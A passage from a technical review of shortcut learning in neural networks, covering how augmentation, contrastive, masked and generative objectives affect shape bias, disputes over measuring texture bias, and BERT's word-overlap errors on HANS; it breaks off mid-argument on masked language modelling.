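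SimCLR had the highest shape bias of the objectives that don't use labels. A network trained on labels with SimCLR's augmentation (random cropping, colour distortion and blur) had a slightly higher shape bias, and it named both shapes and textures more often than SimCLR did. Adopting SimCLR's augmentation and training settings raised the shape bias of the network trained on labels by 18.5 points, and replacing the labels with SimCLR's loss then lowered it by 3.4 points.

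*On the surprising similarities between supervised and self-supervised models* (Geirhos, Narayanappa and colleagues, 2020) compared eight contrastive networks with 24 supervised networks, which are trained on labels. Most of the contrastive networks relied heavily on texture. Three sizes of SimCLR relied on it less, classifying by texture in 58.3% to 61.2% of decisions, but so did Inception-V3, an ordinary supervised network, at 60.7%. The contrastive and supervised networks also tended to misclassify the same images, with about as much overlap between the two groups as within each. Geirhos and colleagues left open whether SimCLR's lower reliance on texture came from its objective or its augmentation. The last row of the table suggests it was mostly the augmentation.

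### Augmentation as part of the objective

Augmentation can change shape bias much more than any of these objectives did. Standard ImageNet training crops a random part of each picture, sometimes as little as 8% of its area, and enlarges it. A small crop of an elephant may show plenty of skin and no outline. When Hermann and colleagues cropped the centre of each picture instead, ResNet-50's shape bias rose from 19.5% to 28.4%.

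Another series of runs kept the random crops and added other changes one after another. Colour distortion raised shape bias from 19.5% to 25.8%, blur raised it to 30.7%, and noise to 36.1%. Requiring each crop to cover at least 64% of the picture raised it to 48.7%, applying the alterations more often to 55.2%, and training three times as long to 62.2%. The network became shape-biased without any change to its objective, but its ImageNet accuracy fell from 76.6% to 71.1%.

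A supervised network can train with or without augmentation, but a contrastive one can't do without it. Kong and Zhang (2022), in *Understanding Masked Image Modeling via Learning Occlusion Invariant Feature*, write the contrastive objective as

$$\min_\theta\; \mathbb{E}_{x}\;\mathcal{M}\big(f_\theta(\mathcal{T}_1(x)),\, f_\theta(\mathcal{T}_2(x))\big),$$

where $x$ is a picture, $f_\theta$ is the encoder, $\mathcal{T}_1$ and $\mathcal{T}_2$ are random alterations, and $\mathcal{M}$ measures how far apart the two results are. If the alterations did nothing, any feature at all would match the two copies, so the alterations determine which features help. SimCLR's recolouring makes it harder to match copies by colour, but its small crops also make the outline less useful, because two crops of one elephant may have only its skin in common.

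Researchers can train a supervised network with SimCLR's augmentation, as Hermann and colleagues did, but SimCLR's objective wouldn't make sense without it. The closest substitute for removing it is to compare SimCLR with Exemplar, which also matches altered copies of a picture but doesn't use colour distortion or blur. Exemplar had a shape bias of 14.4% and SimCLR 37.0%, the lowest and highest in the table. The two methods also use different loss functions and batch sizes, so augmentation may not explain the whole gap.

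### Contrastive and masked models

Masked image models need little augmentation. A masked autoencoder (MAE) has to reconstruct the pixels of each hidden patch, so getting the texture right directly lowers its loss, while minimizing InfoNCE seldom requires such fine surface detail. We would therefore expect masked models to rely more on texture than models trained with InfoNCE.

Park, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *What Do Self-Supervised Vision Transformers Learn?*, compared two vision transformers pretrained on ImageNet, the contrastive model MoCo v3 and the masked model SimMIM. They trained a linear classifier on each and tested it on pictures with altered textures. MoCo v3 relied more on shape than a supervised model did, and SimMIM relied more on texture. SimMIM also lost more accuracy when they added fine-grained noise to the pictures. MoCo v3's later layers drew on information from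 across the whole image, while SimMIM's mostly drew on nearby patches. Fine-tuning the whole network on ImageNet narrowed the gap in shape bias between the two models but didn't close it.

Two other papers seem to disagree. Kong and Zhang found that a supervised model had a lower shape bias than MAE and every other model they tested. Peng, Dong and colleagues (2022), in *A Unified View of Masked Image Modeling*, concluded that masked training increases shape bias. The apparent disagreement might come from differences between the studies in the baseline, what the masked model has to predict, how long it trains and how much of the image is hidden.

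Much of the disagreement about masked models' shape bias arises because studies compare them with different models. Park and colleagues found that models trained to restore pixels had a lower shape bias than MoCo v3, and so did Kong and Zhang. The two studies disagree only about the supervised model, which is a poor baseline because a supervised ResNet-50's shape bias ranged from 19.5% to 62.2% depending on augmentation and training length. Peng and colleagues compared each masked model with the "teacher" whose features it had learned to predict. One teacher was CLIP, a contrastive model, but that result doesn't contradict the other two studies because the student was trained to predict features instead of pixels.

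What a model is trained to predict also seems to affect its shape bias. In Peng and colleagues' method, a teacher network is given the whole image, and a student is given the same image with about 40% hidden and must predict the teacher's features for the hidden part. After fine-tuning, students of both CLIP and MAE had a higher shape bias than their teachers. The MAE case is more informative because teacher and student both trained on masked images, but the teacher predicted pixels and the student predicted features. However, less of each image was hidden from the student, the hidden blocks were larger, and the student learned from a network that had already finished training. Peng and colleagues also trained some students on unmasked images but reported only their accuracy, so it isn't clear how much of the increase in shape bias comes from masking.

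Kong and Zhang changed the target in another way. They kept MAE's masking but replaced pixel restoration with InfoNCE, so that the encoder had to match the visible and hidden parts of a picture. The resulting model had about the same shape bias as MoCo v3, and a higher one than MAE. This doesn't establish that the pixel target causes the reliance on texture, because they also added colour distortion, which raises shape bias by itself. The new model would not train without it. They suspected that patches from one picture share the same colours, which would let the encoder match them by colour alone. They also trained an ordinary MAE with colour distortion, which would have been the right control, but reported only its accuracy.

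Kong and Zhang found that all their masked models moved toward texture as training went on. They suggest that such models learn to complete an object's shape within a few epochs (passes through the data) and spend the rest of training on its texture. This could affect comparisons between released models, which Park and colleagues mostly relied on. The released MAE had trained for 1,600 epochs and MoCo v3 for 300, so some of the difference between them may come from the length of training. The released models also differ in augmentation.

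The **masking ratio**, the share of the image that is hidden, explains less. In *Understanding Masked Autoencoders via Hierarchical Latent Variable Models*, Kong, Ma and colleagues (2023) trained five MAE models for 800 epochs each, varying only this ratio, and then trained linear classifiers on the models' features. The last column gives accuracy on ImageNet-Sketch, a set of black-and-white drawings of ImageNet's categories.

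| Share of image hidden | Shape bias | ImageNet accuracy | Accuracy on sketches |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 13.5% | 47.5% | 7.3% |
| 25% | 25.5% | 53.6% | 10.3% |
| 50% | 24.6% | 60.1% | 12.6% |
| 75% | 25.6% | 67.4% | 15.5% |
| 90% | 20.1% | 63.0% | 10.5% |

Shape bias is nearly flat between masking ratios of 25% and 75%, a range that includes both MAE's usual ratio and the 40% used by Peng and colleagues. It falls only at the extremes. Kong and colleagues had predicted this from a theory in which the encoder learns whatever the visible and hidden parts of a picture have in common. In their theory, the encoder learns mostly local detail when the mask hides very little, because the surrounding pixels are enough to fill the gap, and also when it hides nearly everything, because too little remains visible to identify the object.

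The figures need some caution because Kong and colleagues describe their measure as the share of images that a model classifies correctly by shape, which suggests that they divided by all images. If so, a weak classifier would score low whatever features it used, which may partly explain the result at 10%. The pattern is somewhat different for sketches, where accuracy as a share of ImageNet accuracy rises steadily from 15% to 23% as the hidden share goes from 10% to 75%, then drops to 17%.

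The size of each hidden block had a larger effect. With 75% of the image hidden, widening the blocks from 8 to 32 pixels raised accuracy on sketches from 10.7% to 28.3%, while ImageNet accuracy rose only from 62.6% to 73.3%. This would make sense if the shortcut is to extend the surrounding texture into the gap, which works less well when the gap is wide. The loss, images and encoder patch size stayed the same, so this is cleaner evidence about the effect of an objective's design than most comparisons between objectives.

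### The dispute over measurement

Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, argue that the cue-conflict test, which the findings above depend on, doesn't measure what it is supposed to. Style transfer copies colours and small shapes along with the texture, so a network that seems to follow texture may be using one of those instead. It also spreads the texture over the background, so texture covers more of the image than the shape does. The people in the original study answered by clicking on icons that showed each category's silhouette, which may have nudged them toward shape.

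They instead weakened one cue at a time and measured how much accuracy remained. They disrupted global shape by cutting each picture into a 3-by-3 grid and shuffling the pieces. They used a 6-by-6 grid to disrupt local shape, such as the form of an ear or a wheel. They smoothed away texture with a filter that preserves edges, and removed colour by converting the pictures to greyscale. They tested networks and 20 people on 800 ImageNet pictures. The table gives accuracy on the altered pictures as a percentage of accuracy on the originals.

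| | Global shape disrupted | Local shape disrupted | Texture smoothed | Colour removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 96.5 | 76.3 | 97.9 | 99.9 |
| ResNet-50, basic training | 83.2 | 27.6 | 79.5 | 92.4 |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 94.3 | 61.8 | 86.7 | 94.8 |
| ViT | 93.0 | 63.6 | 92.1 | 97.7 |
| DeiT | 93.8 | 73.0 | 92.6 | 96.9 |
| CLIP | 95.9 | 75.8 | 94.9 | 98.4 |

The basic ResNet-50 lost far more accuracy without local shape than without texture, and Burgert and colleagues conclude that convolutional networks rely mainly on local shape. But by their measures, the 6-by-6 shuffle left about 18% of a picture's shape information, while the filter left about 52% of its texture. The two measures aren't directly comparable, but some of the difference in accuracy probably arose because the shuffle removed more shape than the filter removed texture. Burgert and colleagues also acknowledge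 that shuffling adds false edges where the pieces meet.

The disagreement is also partly about what counts as texture. If the "texture" in a conflict image includes small shapes, a network that classifies by that texture may well also fail when a fine shuffle breaks those shapes up. Both tests suggest that basic convolutional networks depend heavily on small-scale structure.

Kim and colleagues criticize the cue-conflict test more broadly. They asked 88 people to identify shapes and textures in the images and measured how well the answers agreed, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. Agreement was 0.73 for shape but only 0.29 for texture, so people often can't tell what the texture is meant to be. The ratio also doesn't show how well a network recognizes either cue. A network that names the shape in 8% of images and the texture in 2% gets the same score as one that names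 them in 80% and 20%.

Another problem is that testers usually let the network choose only among the test's categories, although it learned to choose among all of ImageNet's. In Kim and colleagues' tests of convolutional networks, accuracy averaged 20% for shape and 30% for texture with restricted answers, but 4% and 21% with the full set. These averages give a shape bias of 40% with restricted answers and 16% with the full set. Restricting the answers can therefore change the measured shape bias as much as changing the objective did in Hermann and colleagues' experiments.

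Kim and colleagues built a replacement called REFINED-BIAS, with 6,000 source images in 20 categories, half of which people recognize mainly by shape and half by texture. It presents each cue separately, accepts answers from all the network's usual categories, and scores shape and texture separately by how highly the network ranks the right answer. Agreement among people rose to 0.98 for shape and 0.80 for texture. Convolutional networks identified 46% of the shapes and 63% of the textures. This gap doesn't show that the networks rely more on texture, because the two scores come from different categories, which may not be equally hard.

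### Which results about objectives still hold

The absolute claim that an objective produces texture-biased models is hard to defend, because which side of the 50% line a model falls on depends on how strong the two cues are and which answers the tester allows. Comparisons between networks on the same images are safer, but the test's flaws can still favour one network. For example, a network trained with colour distortion may learn to ignore colour. If the texture cue includes colour, the network will follow it less often and appear more shape-biased, even if it is no better at recognizing outlines.

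In Hermann and colleagues' experiments, the networks probably did get better at using shape, but by less than the shape-bias figures indicate. Colour distortion raised accuracy on black-and-white sketches from 22.4% to 28.1%. The later changes more than doubled shape bias, from 25.8% to 62.2%, but raised accuracy on sketches only to 30.5%. Accuracy on pictures with their original textures painted over rose more steadily, from 7.7% to 9.9% with colour distortion and then to 14.9% with the later changes.

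The finding that augmentation matters more than the choice between labels and SimCLR's loss is well supported. It doesn't depend on the ratio, since the network trained on labels with SimCLR's augmentation correctly identified more shapes and more textures than SimCLR did. Burgert and colleagues' results also support it. A modern training recipe raised the share of accuracy that ResNet-50 kept without local shape from 27.6% to 61.8%, though the architecture was the same and both versions learned from labels. CLIP is closest to people, but DeiT, which learned from labels, is almost as close. Burgert and colleagues suggest that CLIP's small lead comes from learning from captions, but CLIP also learned from different pictures and far more of them, so the lead is weak evidence about the effect of the objective.

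There is moderately good evidence that contrastive models rely less on texture than masked models that restore pixels. Two groups found this difference, and Park and colleagues' noise test supports it without using conflict images. It is much less certain that the loss itself causes the difference, because the contrastive models also trained with colour distortion, and none of these studies measured the shape bias of a pixel-restoring model trained the same way. There is even less support for the claim that masking itself raises or lowers shape bias, since the result changes with the target and the baseline.

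## Classifiers that model the whole input

Most image classifiers learn $p(y\mid x)$, the probability of a label $y$ given an input $x$. Once elephant skin is enough for such a discriminative classifier to answer "elephant" with confidence, its loss is close to zero and it has little reason to learn the outline. A generative classifier learns the reverse, $p(x\mid y)$, which is how likely this exact picture is among pictures of elephants. It then gets the label from Bayes' rule:

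$$p(y\mid x)=\frac{p(x\mid y)\,p(y)}{\sum_{y'}p(x\mid y')\,p(y')}.$$

If all labels are equally common, a generative classifier picks the one under which the input is most likely. A good model of elephant pictures has to get the skin, the outline and the background right, so the classifier can't minimize its training loss by learning skin alone. The idea goes back at least to the statistician Ronald Fisher's discriminant analysis of 1936, but until recently generative models were too weak to compete on photographs or long texts.

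### How a diffusion model or a language model classifies

A diffusion model generates pictures by starting from random noise and removing it step by step. During training it receives a picture mixed with noise, along with a label or caption, and predicts the noise. Li, Prabhudesai and colleagues (2023), in *Your Diffusion Model is Secretly a Zero-Shot Classifier*, used such models as classifiers without further training. Their method draws some noise $\epsilon$ and a noise level $t$, and mixes the noise into the picture:

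$$x_t=\sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}\,x+\sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\,\epsilon.$$

Here $\bar\alpha_t$ sets how much of the picture remains. The network then predicts the noise once for each candidate label. After many draws, the method chooses the label with the lowest average squared error, because up to a constant and a scaling factor

$$\log p(x\mid y)\approx-\,\mathbb{E}_{t,\epsilon}\lVert\epsilon-\epsilon_\theta(x_t,y)\rVert^2,$$

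where $\epsilon_\theta$ is the network's prediction. The error depends much more on the particular noise than on the label, so the method uses the same draws for every label. For a photograph of a Great Pyrenees dog, the errors under "Great Pyrenees" and "Samoyed" both varied widely between draws, but the difference between them was much steadier.

This method is very slow. Using Stable Diffusion, a text-to-image model, it took 18 seconds to classify one photograph of a pet by breed and about 1,000 seconds to classify one ImageNet photograph, which has 1,000 possible labels. It took this long even though it saves time by trying each label with a few draws and using the rest on the most promising labels.

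A language model can compute $p(x\mid y)$ exactly. Li, Kumar and Pathak (2025), in *Generative Classifiers Avoid Shortcut Solutions*, put a special token for the label at the start of each text and trained the model on ordinary next-token prediction:

$$\log p(x\mid y)=\sum_t\log p(x_t\mid x_{<t},\,y).$$

To classify a new text, they ran the model once with each label and chose the label that made the text most likely. With two labels, this takes two runs instead of one.

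### Results on five benchmarks

Li and colleagues compared generative and discriminative classifiers, all trained from scratch, on five benchmarks. Waterbirds shows land birds and water birds, usually against a matching background. In CelebA, the task is to recognize blond hair, and very few of the blond people in the training photographs are men. Camelyon17 has tissue slides from three hospitals for training and a fourth for testing. FMoW has satellite images from different regions and times. In CivilComments, the task is to recognize toxic online comments, and mentions of a demographic group can mislead the classifier.

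In the table, "average" is accuracy on data like the training data. "Hard" is accuracy on data from the new hospital for Camelyon17 and worst-group accuracy for the other datasets. For FMoW, the "hard" data also comes from a different time. The third column gives the best result from three discriminative methods meant to counter shortcuts. All figures are percentages.

| Benchmark | Standard training, average | Standard training, hard | Best of three remedies, hard | Generative, average | Generative, hard |
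|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 88.8 | 32.2 | 32.9 | 96.8 | 79.4 |
| CelebA | 92.4 | 50.5 | 68.9 | 91.2 | 69.4 |
| Camelyon17 | 95.2 | 78.3 | 78.3 | 98.3 | 90.8 |
| FMoW | 51.1 | 27.5 | 31.8 | 62.8 | 35.8 |
| CivilComments | 90.6 | 53.3 | 58.1 | 79.8 | 61.4 |

The generative classifier had the highest hard accuracy on all five datasets, although it was trained without information about which features were spurious. On CelebA, it beat a classifier trained with balanced classes by only half a point. On CivilComments, its worst-group accuracy was 8 points higher than with standard training, but its average accuracy was almost 11 points lower.

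Li and colleagues plotted average accuracy against worst-group accuracy for many training runs. On Waterbirds, where the generative classifier's gain was largest, it lay on the same trend line as the discriminative classifiers. It may therefore just classify these pictures better overall, without being especially resistant to misleading backgrounds. On CelebA and CivilComments, it had higher worst-group accuracy than discriminative classifiers with the same average accuracy, which is stronger evidence that it relies less on shortcuts.

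The models in the image comparisons also differed in more than their objectives. The diffusion model had 395 million parameters, compared with 26 million for the smallest discriminative network, although larger discriminative networks did not close the gap. The diffusion model also worked on images compressed by an encoder pretrained on other data. With a simple compression fitted only to each benchmark's images instead, hard accuracy rose from 90.8% to 93.8% on Camelyon17 but fell from 79.4% to 61.7% on Waterbirds. The pretrained encoder may therefore account for more than a third of the Waterbirds gain.

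Training from scratch makes the comparison fair but keeps the scores low. *Breaking Spurious Correlations via Generative Randomization and Cross-Variant Self-Supervised Learning* (2026) lists worst-group accuracies of 91.6% and 92.3% on Waterbirds for two discriminative methods that use an ImageNet-pretrained network and background labels. A developer who has both the network and the labels can do better than the generative classifier did. Pretraining alone may not be enough, since a pretrained network that Li and colleagues fine-tuned on CelebA still fell well short of the generative classifier's trend.

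Other generative classifiers haven't always been more robust. Chen, Inouye and Gao (2025), in *Your VAR Model is Secretly an Efficient and Explainable Generative Classifier*, built one from a model that predicts an image's tokens from coarse to fine. Their classifier rules out most labels using the first 55 of 680 tokens. On 100 ImageNet classes, it needs 89 times less computation than a diffusion classifier and loses less than one point of accuracy, but it did not show the diffusion classifier's robustness to changed data. The robustness of image classifiers may therefore depend on diffusion as well as on modelling $p(x\mid y)$.

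For text, Kasa, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Generative or Discriminative?*, trained several kinds of classifier from scratch on nine datasets and then corrupted the test inputs. Their largest autoregressive generative classifier lost a tenth of its performance when they randomly deleted 38% of the tokens. A discriminative encoder lost that much at 51%, and a text diffusion model at 54%. Kasa and colleagues point out that random deletions don't test for shortcuts, so this doesn't contradict the CivilComments result, but it does mean that a classifier can resist one kind of change and be fragile under another.

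### Why modelling the input might help

Li and colleagues attribute their results to gradient starvation. They measured the gradient size for each CivilComments training example and averaged it separately for the majority group and a minority group of toxic comments about Black people. In the discriminative classifier, the majority group's gradient quickly fell to nearly zero. The minority group's gradient started high and fell later, as one would expect if the network first learned the shortcut and then memorized the exceptions. In the generative classifier, the two groups' gradients were about equal and grew slightly during training.

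A large gradient doesn't necessarily teach a model much about the labels, though. On average, knowing the label can reduce the loss on a whole comment by at most the label's entropy, which is no more than $\ln 2\approx0.69$ for two labels. A 100-token comment with a loss of 3 per token has a total loss of 300. Nearly all of the training signal is therefore for predicting words in general, and a model can miss much of the link between wording and toxicity with little increase in loss. This may partly explain why the generative classifier's average accuracy on CivilComments was so low.

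Another experiment tested whether learning to predict the text helps by itself. Li and colleagues trained three language models with the same architecture and number of parameters on CivilComments. The first learned to predict only the label. The second was trained with the label token at the end of each comment, so it learned to predict the comment and then the label. The third was the generative classifier, trained with the label token at the start.

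| Training objective | Average accuracy | Worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| $p(y\mid x)$ | 91.4% | 35.7% |
| $p(x)$ and $p(y\mid x)$ | 91.7% | 35.4% |
| $p(x\mid y)$ | 79.8% | 61.4% |

Adding $p(x)$ made no real difference, while moving the label to the start raised worst-group accuracy by 26 points. This is striking because both orders describe the same joint probability:

$$\log p(x,y)=\log p(x)+\log p(y\mid x)=\log p(y)+\log p(x\mid y).$$

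Two perfect models would therefore give identical answers, so the difference must come from what an imperfect model learns from limited data. A gradient that never vanishes can't alone explain the difference, because the model with the label at the end also had to predict every word.

A more likely explanation is where the label enters. With the label at the end, the model can learn a great deal about insults in order to predict text, then ignore it all when it predicts the label from a shortcut. With the label at the start, every word is a chance to learn how toxic and harmless comments differ. The final decision then adds up the evidence from all the words:

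$$\log\frac{p(x\mid\text{toxic})}{p(x\mid\text{harmless})}=\sum_t\log\frac{p(x_t\mid x_{<t},\text{toxic})}{p(x_t\mid x_{<t},\text{harmless})}.$$

The name of a demographic group contributes to this sum, but an insult later in the comment can outweigh it.

The 26-point gain may overstate the generative classifier's advantage, for two reasons. The usual discriminative encoder reached 53.3% on the worst group, so the advantage over normal practice is much smaller. The drop in average accuracy also suggests that the classifiers may have had different thresholds. If the worst group consists of toxic comments, a classifier that labels more comments toxic will do better there and worse on average, whatever features it uses. Adjusting the discriminative models' thresholds to match would show how much of the gain comes from this difference.

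### What this implies for generative pretraining

Developers pretrain language models on $p(x)$, then usually fine-tune or prompt them to produce an answer after the input, which means using $p(y\mid x)$. If the result for the model with the label at the end also applied to these language models, generative pretraining alone would not prevent them from using shortcuts. The models would have learned the core features but could answer without using them.

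The experiment can't settle this, because it differs from pretraining in ways that probably matter. The generative classifiers for text had at most 42 million parameters and were trained only on the benchmark's comments, in which the spurious correlation holds. A large and varied collection of text would contain many counterexamples. The classifiers also learned the text and the labels at the same time, so they could adopt the shortcut before learning anything better. A pretrained model already has many features before it is trained on any labels, and the earlier experiment on dogs, cats and colour suggests that this can change which feature is easiest to learn.

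The average accuracy also suggests that the experiment left out most of what makes pretraining useful. Pretraining on text usually improves a classifier a good deal, but adding $p(x)$ here raised average accuracy by only 0.3 points. A better test would fine-tune the same large pretrained model twice, once with the label before the text and once with the label after it.

### A Gaussian example

Li and colleagues also compared the two approaches on data simple enough to analyse. The label $y$ is $-1$ or $+1$, and each example has one core feature, one spurious feature and 1,024 noise features:

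$$x_{\text{core}}\sim\mathcal{N}(y,\sigma^2),\qquad x_{\text{spu}}=\begin{cases}\;\;\,yB&\text{with probability }0.9\\-yB&\text{with probability }0.1\end{cases},\qquad x_{\text{noise}}\sim\mathcal{N}(0,\sigma_{\text{noise}}^2 I).$$

With $\sigma=0.15$, the core feature alone separates the two classes almost perfectly. The discriminative method was logistic regression, and the generative one was linear discriminant analysis (LDA). LDA fits a Gaussian to each class, with separate means $\mu_{+}$ and $\mu_{-}$ but a shared covariance $\Sigma$. It classifies by the sign of $w\cdot x$, where $w=\Sigma^{-1}(\mu_{+}-\mu_{-})$.

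LDA and logistic regression had similar average accuracy, but LDA stayed just as accurate when the spurious feature pointed to the wrong class. It put almost no weight on that feature after as few as 16 training examples, while logistic regression needed thousands. This is because logistic regression converges to the line with the widest margin when some line separates the training data. A large spurious feature widens the margin for nine examples in ten, and the model can use the many noise features to memorize the rest.

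LDA instead divides each feature's difference in means by its variance within a class. For the core feature this gives a weight of $2/\sigma^2$. The spurious feature has class means of $\pm0.8B$ and a variance of $0.36B^2$, so its weight is $1.6B/0.36B^2\approx4.44/B$. With unlimited data, the score is therefore

$$w\cdot x=\frac{2}{\sigma^2}\,x_{\text{core}}+\frac{4.44}{B}\,x_{\text{spu}}.$$

The spurious feature always adds or subtracts 4.44, however large $B$ is. At $\sigma=0.15$ the core feature contributes about 89, so it wins easily.

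When Li and colleagues raised $\sigma$ to 0.6, the result reversed, and LDA did worse than logistic regression both on average and on the minority group. This can happen because, by the formula, the core feature now contributes only about 5.6 on average, barely more than the spurious one. LDA also gives the spurious feature too much weight, because it assumes that a feature with only two possible values follows a bell curve. The spurious feature is right nine times in ten, so it should change the log-odds by $\ln 9\approx2.2$, about half as much as it does in LDA. With unlimited data, LDA would classify 63% of the minority group correctly, and logistic regression, which would learn the correct weight, about 84%.

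A generative classifier thus favours features that vary little within a class, whether or not they are core features. This works well when the spurious feature varies more than the core one. It would fail with a spurious feature such as a watermark that appears in nearly every picture of one class.

Which method does better also depends on the amount of noise. With 32 training examples, LDA tended to have better average and minority accuracy when the noise features were large, and logistic regression when they were small. In between, logistic regression often had better average accuracy and LDA better minority accuracy, as on CelebA and CivilComments. But developers can't determine $B$ or $\sigma_{\text{noise}}$ from a collection of photographs, so they can't yet use these results to choose a method in advance.

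### Shape bias and likeness to people

Interest in generative image classifiers comes partly from an earlier result on shape bias, the share of answers that follow an object's shape rather than its texture when the two conflict. Jaini, Clark and Geirhos (2023), in *Intriguing Properties of Generative Classifiers*, measured it for three text-to-image models. Imagen scored 99%, Stable Diffusion 93% and Parti 92%, compared with an average of 96% for people and 21% for a standard ResNet-50. However, the models differed in data, size and image resolution as well as in their objectives.

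Noise could explain part of Imagen's shape bias. When Jaini and colleagues trained and tested a ResNet-50 on images with diffusion-style noise, its shape bias rose to 78%, although its accuracy on a set of distorted images fell from 56% to 43%. Low resolution could also contribute, because Imagen first shrinks every picture to 64 by 64 pixels, which removes fine texture. *Low-Pass Filtering Improves Behavioral Alignment of Vision Models* (Wolff, Klein and colleagues, 2026) tested the same change on a CLIP model, which has a contrastive objective rather than a generative one. Shrinking the input raised the model's shape bias from 60% to 91%, and blurring it raised the bias to 96%.

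These explanations don't cover Parti, which predicts image tokens one after another without diffusion noise and works at 256 by 256 pixels. The wording of the labels may have affected its score. CLIP's shape bias was 57% when Jaini and colleagues averaged over 80 phrasings of each label, but 80% with a single phrasing, the method they used for the generative models. The generative models' high scores are therefore weak evidence that the generative objective caused their shape bias.

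Chang Ortega, Le Lan and colleagues (2026), in *Not Too Generative, Not Too Discriminative*, ran a better-controlled comparison using joint energy-based models. Such a network gives each label a score $f(x)[y]$, and the same scores define both probabilities:

$$p(y\mid x)=\frac{e^{f(x)[y]}}{\sum_{y'}e^{f(x)[y']}},\qquad p(x)\propto\sum_{y}e^{f(x)[y]}.$$

For each type of data, they trained eleven networks with the same architecture to maximize

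$$\alpha\,c\,\log p(x)+(1-\alpha)\log p(y\mid x),$$

where $c$ keeps the gradients of the two terms at a similar size. They varied $\alpha$ from 0, which is purely discriminative, to 1, which is purely generative, and compared the networks with people on six kinds of task.

On every measure, the most human-like network was trained on a mixture of the two objectives. The best $\alpha$ ranged from 0.3, for relying on the same parts of a picture as people do, to 0.8, for being unsure about the same pictures, and was between 0.5 and 0.6 for most other measures. Shape bias rose steadily with $\alpha$ and reached nearly 70% in the best mixed networks. An earlier study had found that a generative model matched people's judgments of glossiness better than a discriminative model with a different architecture. Among networks with the same architecture, the purely discriminative one matched these judgments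 better than the purely generative one, and an even mixture matched them better than either.

This is good evidence that the objective affects how human-like a network is, but it isn't evidence against generative classifiers. At $\alpha=1$ the network learns only $p(x)$ and never sees a label. A classifier that learns $p(x\mid y)$ implicitly learns both $p(x)$ and $p(y\mid x)$, because $p(x\mid y)\,p(y) = p(y\mid x)\,p(x)$. Apart from the rescaling by $c$, it therefore sits in the middle of the range of $\alpha$, close to where most of the best results were.

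Adding $p(x)$ changed these networks' behaviour but did not improve worst-group accuracy on CivilComments. One possible reason is that an energy-based network uses the same scores to model the input and predict the label, so learning $p(x)$ directly changes the scores that decide the label, whereas the language model could keep word prediction and label prediction largely separate. The two studies also measured different things, and a network can resemble people in its use of shape and still follow a misleading background. Testing the eleven ImageNet networks on groups with misleading backgrounds would show whether the same mixture also reduces shortcuts.

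## Word overlap and surface matching in text encoders

CLIP's text encoder loses much of the word order in a caption. Encoders that keep word order may still ignore it after fine-tuning, because the words alone often give the right answer. The best-studied case is natural-language inference, in which a model reads two sentences and decides whether the first entails the second, contradicts it or does neither. A model that only checks whether the first sentence contains all the words of the second will wrongly answer that "The doctor was paid by the actor" entails "The doctor paid the actor".

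McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, built a test called HANS for this shortcut and two narrower versions of it. Under the first narrower version, a sentence entails any unbroken run of its words, so "The doctor near the actor danced" seems to entail "The actor danced". Under the second, a sentence entails any complete clause or phrase within it, so "If the artist slept, the actor ran" seems to entail "The artist slept". For each of the three shortcuts, they wrote five sentence templates on which it gives the right answer and five on which it gives the wrong one, and generated 1,000 examples from each template. They chose nouns and verbs that make sense in any combination, so a model can't reject wrong answers as implausible, as it can on ARO.

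BERT was then the leading model on this task. Fine-tuned on MNLI, a standard collection of about 393,000 sentence pairs, it scored 84% on MNLI's own test. On HANS it was right 95% to 99% of the time when the answer was "entails", but only 16%, 4% and 16% of the time on the examples where the three shortcuts fail. When the only difference between the two sentences was that the subject and object were swapped, it scored zero. Two older models without pretraining scored between 1% and 3% where the shortcuts fail. Crowd workers averaged 76% and did about equally well on both kinds of example, so the shortcuts probably didn't cause their mistakes.

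Training on MNLI does little to discourage the word-overlap rule, which gives the right label for 2,158 pairs and the wrong one for only 261, fewer than one in a thousand training pairs. In 133 of the 261, only the first sentence contains a negation, so a model can label them correctly by learning that "not" means contradiction and still use the overlap rule elsewhere. When McCoy and colleagues added 30,000 HANS-like pairs to the training data, BERT scored almost 100% on HANS, partly because it learned the templates. On a separate set of comparisons between animals and people, where the overlap rule also fails, the added pairs raised BERT's accuracy from 28% to 73% for short sentences but only from 26% to 33% for long ones.

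BERT could probably already tell subjects from objects. McCoy and colleagues point to earlier work in which it did well at matching verbs to their subjects, which requires that distinction. They conclude that BERT didn't learn from MNLI how to apply this knowledge to inference.

### Pretraining and rare counterexamples

In *An Empirical Study on Robustness to Spurious Correlations using Pre-trained Language Models*, Tu, Lalwani and colleagues (2020) studied how pretraining improves accuracy on HANS. A model that always answers "entails" scores 50% on the whole test. BERT's architecture with random starting weights scored 49.9%, pretrained BERT 62.5%, and a larger pretrained BERT 71.4%. RoBERTa, which has the same architecture but was pretrained on about ten times as much text, scored 74.1% at the smaller size and 77.1% at the larger. If the larger RoBERTa got nearly all the "entails" examples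 right, it got a little over half of the others right.

These gains depended on the few counterexamples in MNLI. Tu and colleagues removed the non-entailment pairs whose sentences shared the most words. With 6.4% removed, most of the pretrained models did about as badly on HANS as models without pretraining. Removing the same number of pairs at random didn't have this effect. Pretraining had made the models better at learning from rare counterexamples, but it hadn't taught them to reject the shortcut without them.

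Learning from exceptions also takes time. Accuracy on MNLI levelled off after about three passes through the data, while accuracy on HANS kept rising until about the tenth. A developer who stops training when the ordinary test score stops improving will therefore stop too early.

Models need more examples to learn harder exceptions. In a second task, models had to tell whether two questions mean the same thing, and the test used pairs such as "Are all dogs smart or can some be dumb?" and "Are all dogs dumb or can some be smart?" The training data contained 247 counterexamples, and pretraining hardly helped. BERT scored 36.1%, the same network without pretraining 40.6%, and the larger RoBERTa 39.5%. When Tu and colleagues trained models directly on such pairs, the models needed nearly 12,000 of them to reach about 90%, but quickly reached 100% on HANS.

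The experiments show that pretraining helps, and more text and larger models seem to help further. But all of these pretrained models used a masked objective, so the experiments don't show whether another objective would have done better or worse.

### Why masking might protect against spurious words

There is a theoretical argument that masked pretraining in particular should help, from Chiang (2021), in *On a Benefit of Mask Language Modeling*. Let $X_1$ be a spurious word, $X_2$ the rest of the text and $Y$ the label, and assume that $X_2$ fully determines $Y$. A perfect masked model can hide the word and compute its probability distribution from the context,

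$$\Pi = P(X_1\mid X_2).$$

Chiang's first theorem is that this prediction is at least as informative about the label as the word itself:

$$I(\Pi;Y)\ge I(X_1;Y).$$

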